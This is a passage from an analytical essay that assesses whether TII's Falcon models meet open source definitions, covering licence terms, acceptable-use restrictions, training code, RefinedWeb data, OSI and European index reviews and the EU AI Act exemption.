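The unknown cells cannot rescue Falcon 2 or Falcon 3, because a binding list of forbidden uses already breaks the Open Source AI Definition.

It is slightly easier to argue that TII's policy meets the older Open Source Definition, because criterion 6 protects "fields of endeavour" and harassment would not normally count as one. But the policy also forbids harming living beings "in any way". Read literally, that excludes the meat industry and much animal research, which are fields of endeavour in the ordinary sense.

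### Training code

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes how TII trained Falcon 7B, 40B and 180B using its own software, Gigatron, which could spread the work over as many as 4,096 chips. The paper explains the software's design and gives pseudocode for three routines, but it lists only the three models and an extract of the web data as releases.

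An outside team could therefore learn much about how TII trained Falcon but would have to write its own software. Unless TII has published Gigatron and its filtering programs elsewhere, Falcon 40B fails the code requirement of the Open Source AI Definition despite its Apache licence.

### RefinedWeb and the rest of the data

TII used the same data mixture for all three models. English web pages made up 76 per cent and pages in other European languages 8 per cent. The rest was books (6 per cent), online conversations (5 per cent), computer code (3 per cent) and technical writing (2 per cent).

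The English web pages come from RefinedWeb, a dataset of about 5 trillion tokens. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, explain how TII made it from CommonCrawl, a public archive of the web:

1. TII removed adult and fraudulent sites, using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in web addresses.
2. It extracted the main text of each page and kept the pages that a classifier identified as English.
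3. It discarded spam, repetitive text and stray lines such as "3 likes".
4. It deleted near-identical documents, then exact repeated passages.

About 12 per cent of the archive survived. TII published 600 billion tokens of the resulting dataset, also about 12 per cent, and the paper's datasheet recorded no plan to share the full version. The published tokens could account for at most about 17 per cent of the 3.5 trillion used to train Falcon 180B and 60 per cent of the trillion used for Falcon 40B.

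The description of the web data probably meets the definition, since the archive is public and the paper gives the filtering rules in detail. The other sources are harder to reconstruct. Almazrouei and colleagues name them, but say that TII tuned each source's filters by hand after looking at samples of what the filters kept and rejected, so another team would have to make those judgements again.

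TII does worse under the stricter reading in the OSI's FAQ, which requires developers to share all the training data they legally can. TII released an eighth of RefinedWeb under a permissive licence, and there is no obvious legal obstacle that applied only to the rest.

### The OSI's assessment of Falcon

The OSI has never certified or formally rejected a Falcon model, but volunteers examined one while the OSI was drafting its definition of open source AI. The OSI's FAQ lists Falcon, BLOOM and Starcoder2 among systems that "would probably pass if they changed their licenses/legal terms". Its final report on the drafting process omits "probably".

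Neither document says which Falcon model the volunteers examined. Most of the reviews took place in May 2024, before Falcon 3 and Falcon-H1 existed. Falcon 40B had been under Apache 2.0 for a year and did not need a new licence. Falcon 180B is therefore the most likely candidate, although TII released Falcon 2 11B that month.

The assessment rests on thin evidence. *Initial Report on Definition Validation*, a post on the OSI's forum, names two reviewers for Falcon, from the companies Nutanix and LINAGORA. Nobody from TII took part. According to the post, the developers' absence left "wide knowledge gaps" in seven of the reviews, including Falcon's, and reviewers struggled to find the documents for each component. When someone later asked for a final write-up, the organiser replied that the group had not got much further without the developers' help.

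The reviewers also worked from early drafts of the definition. Their finding that Falcon "would probably pass" is hard to reconcile with the apparent absence of Gigatron, and is more safely read as a sign that Falcon was better documented than Llama 2 or Grok. Some people have repeated the result without its condition. For example, slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open source offices, list Falcon simply as an example of open source AI.

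### The European index

The European Open Source AI Index (OSAI Index), a Dutch-funded catalogue, assesses models component by component. Its September 2025 entry on Falcon-H1 is less favourable than the OSI's remark. The entry lists the weights, a detailed model card, a paper and a description of the hardware as available, but no training code and only a small sample of the base model's training data. It describes the licence as "not an open license".

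The finding on data is weaker than the other two because the index supports it by quoting a blog post about the first Falcon models, which TII trained mainly on RefinedWeb. The post does not establish what TII used for Falcon-H1 two years later. For the later stage of training, in which the model learned to follow instructions, the index does cite the Falcon-H1 paper and says it describes the data. The entry also calls the licence the "Falcon LLM License" and links to a page for Falcon 3, but its verdict is right for the TII Falcon License.

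Falcon 40B's open licence did not give it a high openness score either. *How Open Are Open Models?* reports on a Radboud University study that rated Falcon-40B-Instruct fully open on two characteristics and partially open on five. The study rated OLMo 7B Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI, fully open on 12 and partially open on one.

### "Source" and "Object" in TII's licences

Critics can also cite TII's own definitions. In May 2023, TII changed Apache's definitions, adding training datasets to "Source" and trained models to "Object" form, which covers compiled programs. Every custom licence since has kept both additions and says that TII initially releases the model "in Object form only".

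Criterion 2 of the Open Source Definition requires source code in the preferred form for modification. Under its own definitions, TII is distributing something like a compiled program without its source.

This is less of a concession than it seems. The definitions determine what the licence covers and do not stop TII from publishing data separately, as it did with the RefinedWeb extract. The OSI also disagrees with the definitions, since it counts the weights as part of the preferred form and denies that training data is equivalent to source code. TII's wording therefore supports Schneier's view of training data more than the OSI's.

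The argument also doesn't apply to Falcon 40B, because Apache 2.0 has neither of TII's additions. For the later models, it shows that TII's lawyers did not regard weights as source, even while TII promoted the models as open source.

### Should an open licence forbid harmful uses?

Supporters of responsible-use licences argue that a language model can do more harm than most software, so its developer should have some legal way to object to harmful uses. Without an acceptable-use policy, TII would have no claim against someone who used Falcon harmfully but lawfully.

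Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* compares the policies of 30 developers and calls TII's acceptable use policy "fairly minimal". Stability AI, which also released its weights, listed more than 45 prohibited uses. TII bans false information only if it is verifiably false and the user intends harm, while some developers ban misinformation altogether. TII's wording also helps safety researchers, who may need a model to produce falsehoods to test it but do not intend harm.

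Enforcement is the main practical difficulty. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close an abuser's account, but TII cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy. Klyman noted that nobody had tested in court whether Responsible AI Licenses are enforceable, and that few people would be paid to enforce them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points to models that were allegedly put to Chinese military use although their licences prohibited it. It concludes that access to the weights is a more pressing concern than the legal terms.

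Klyman argues that restrictions can deter people even if nobody enforces them, because most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy. But TII's policy is not very clear. It forbids users to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". The words "or otherwise" suggest that disparagement counts only if it amounts to harassment, so honest criticism would be allowed. A cautious company lawyer could not be sure of that reading, and the licence does not specify which country's courts would decide.

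The ban on breaking "any applicable" law raises a more serious objection. In a country where criticising officials is a crime, a journalist who uses Falcon 3 to draft such criticism breaks the licence as well as the law. The OSI leaves responsible development and regulation out of its AI definition and treats them as a separate discussion, though the definition does not stop developers from following ethical practices.

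Restrictions are therefore easier to defend in principle than in the form TII wrote them. TII's policy probably discourages some careful companies from doubtful uses but does little to stop anyone determined to cause harm. Even a well-drafted policy would fail the OSI's definitions, which make no exception for restrictions that do more good than harm.

### TII's case for calling Falcon open

TII presents its custom licences as open, with safeguards. The *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024) calls the Falcon 2 licence "permissive" and says its policy promotes responsible use. TII's website still describes Falcon 3 as open source. TII has also launched the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit meant to promote open source generative AI, which reflects its ambitions but does not change the terms of any licence.

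A better argument is that TII published a lot about its early models. Almazrouei and colleagues complained that developers had documented little about recent leading models, and offered their own account as a remedy. They called Falcon 180B's training run the largest openly documented at the time. Today a company can also run or modify any of the five models in the table, and sell products built on them, without paying TII, apart from the hosting restriction on Falcon 180B.

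Many users care more about what they can do with a model than about whether it meets a formal definition. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Its members knew that many "open" releases lacked data and code, but they judged a release mainly by how they could use the weights. They saw little practical value in full training pipelines because they could not afford to retrain a large model. Falcon 180B is an extreme example, since it was trained on 4,096 data-centre chips, which few organisations have available.

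Open weights are useful for the reasons they give, but those reasons do not make the licence open source. A small firm that never intends to retrain Falcon-H1 still has to follow TII's policy and watch for changes to it.

### Is the OSI's data rule too lax or too strict?

Whether Falcon 40B meets the OSI's data requirement depends on a rule that people criticise from both sides. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit, considers the rule too lax because a substantially equivalent dataset is not the original. Some members of Debian would go further and refuse to distribute most models that meet the OSI's definition, because nobody can redistribute all of the data used to train those models.

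In *We heard you*, a thread on the OSI's forum, a critic compared a model with undisclosed data to a recipe that calls for mermaid tears, and gave YouTube transcripts as the real-life equivalent. TII names YouTube subtitles as a source of Falcon's training data, but a developer who wanted to repeat the training would still have to obtain them.

Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, a commentary on a legal blog, argues that a rule demanding all the data would be too restrictive because of copyright, trade secrets and technical barriers to copying. The OSI expects that such a rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024) reports that Meta immediately rejected even the existing definition.

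Few developers meet the current rule. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the "data recipe" the OSI asks for. TII's secrecy about data is therefore normal for the industry, and it described RefinedWeb better than most developers describe their data.

But full disclosure is possible, even for publicly funded projects like TII's. Mozilla's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium that released its national model's weights, data and training code. In Abu Dhabi, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence helped to found LLM360, whose Amber and CrystalCoder models passed the OSI's test in 2024. LLM360 supplied the evidence for its own review, so the finding was not independent, but it shows that a developer with ties to the emirate could aim for the full standard.

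Falcon 180B and the later models in the table would fail under a stricter or looser data rule, because their licences already disqualify them. The data rule matters only for Falcon 40B, which would still need its training code released to qualify.

### The AI Act's exemption

The European Union's AI Act has its own test, which TII might pass more easily. The Act excuses providers of open source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Klyman notes that one of these duties is to disclose any acceptable-use policy to regulators and to companies that build on the model. *MusGO* (2025), a framework for rating music-generating models, points out that the Act's test requires providers to publish weights, architecture and usage information but does not mention training data. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add that the licence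 must let people use, modify and distribute the model freely, and that the provider may not charge for it. Research-only terms and separate licences for particular commercial uses disqualify a model, so Falcon 180B's hosting clause would probably rule it out. The guidelines allow proportionate restrictions on uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights, which TII could cite to defend its ban on exploiting minors. It would have more trouble defending its ban on disparagement or its power to add new bans at any time, so it is uncertain whether models under the TII Falcon License qualify.
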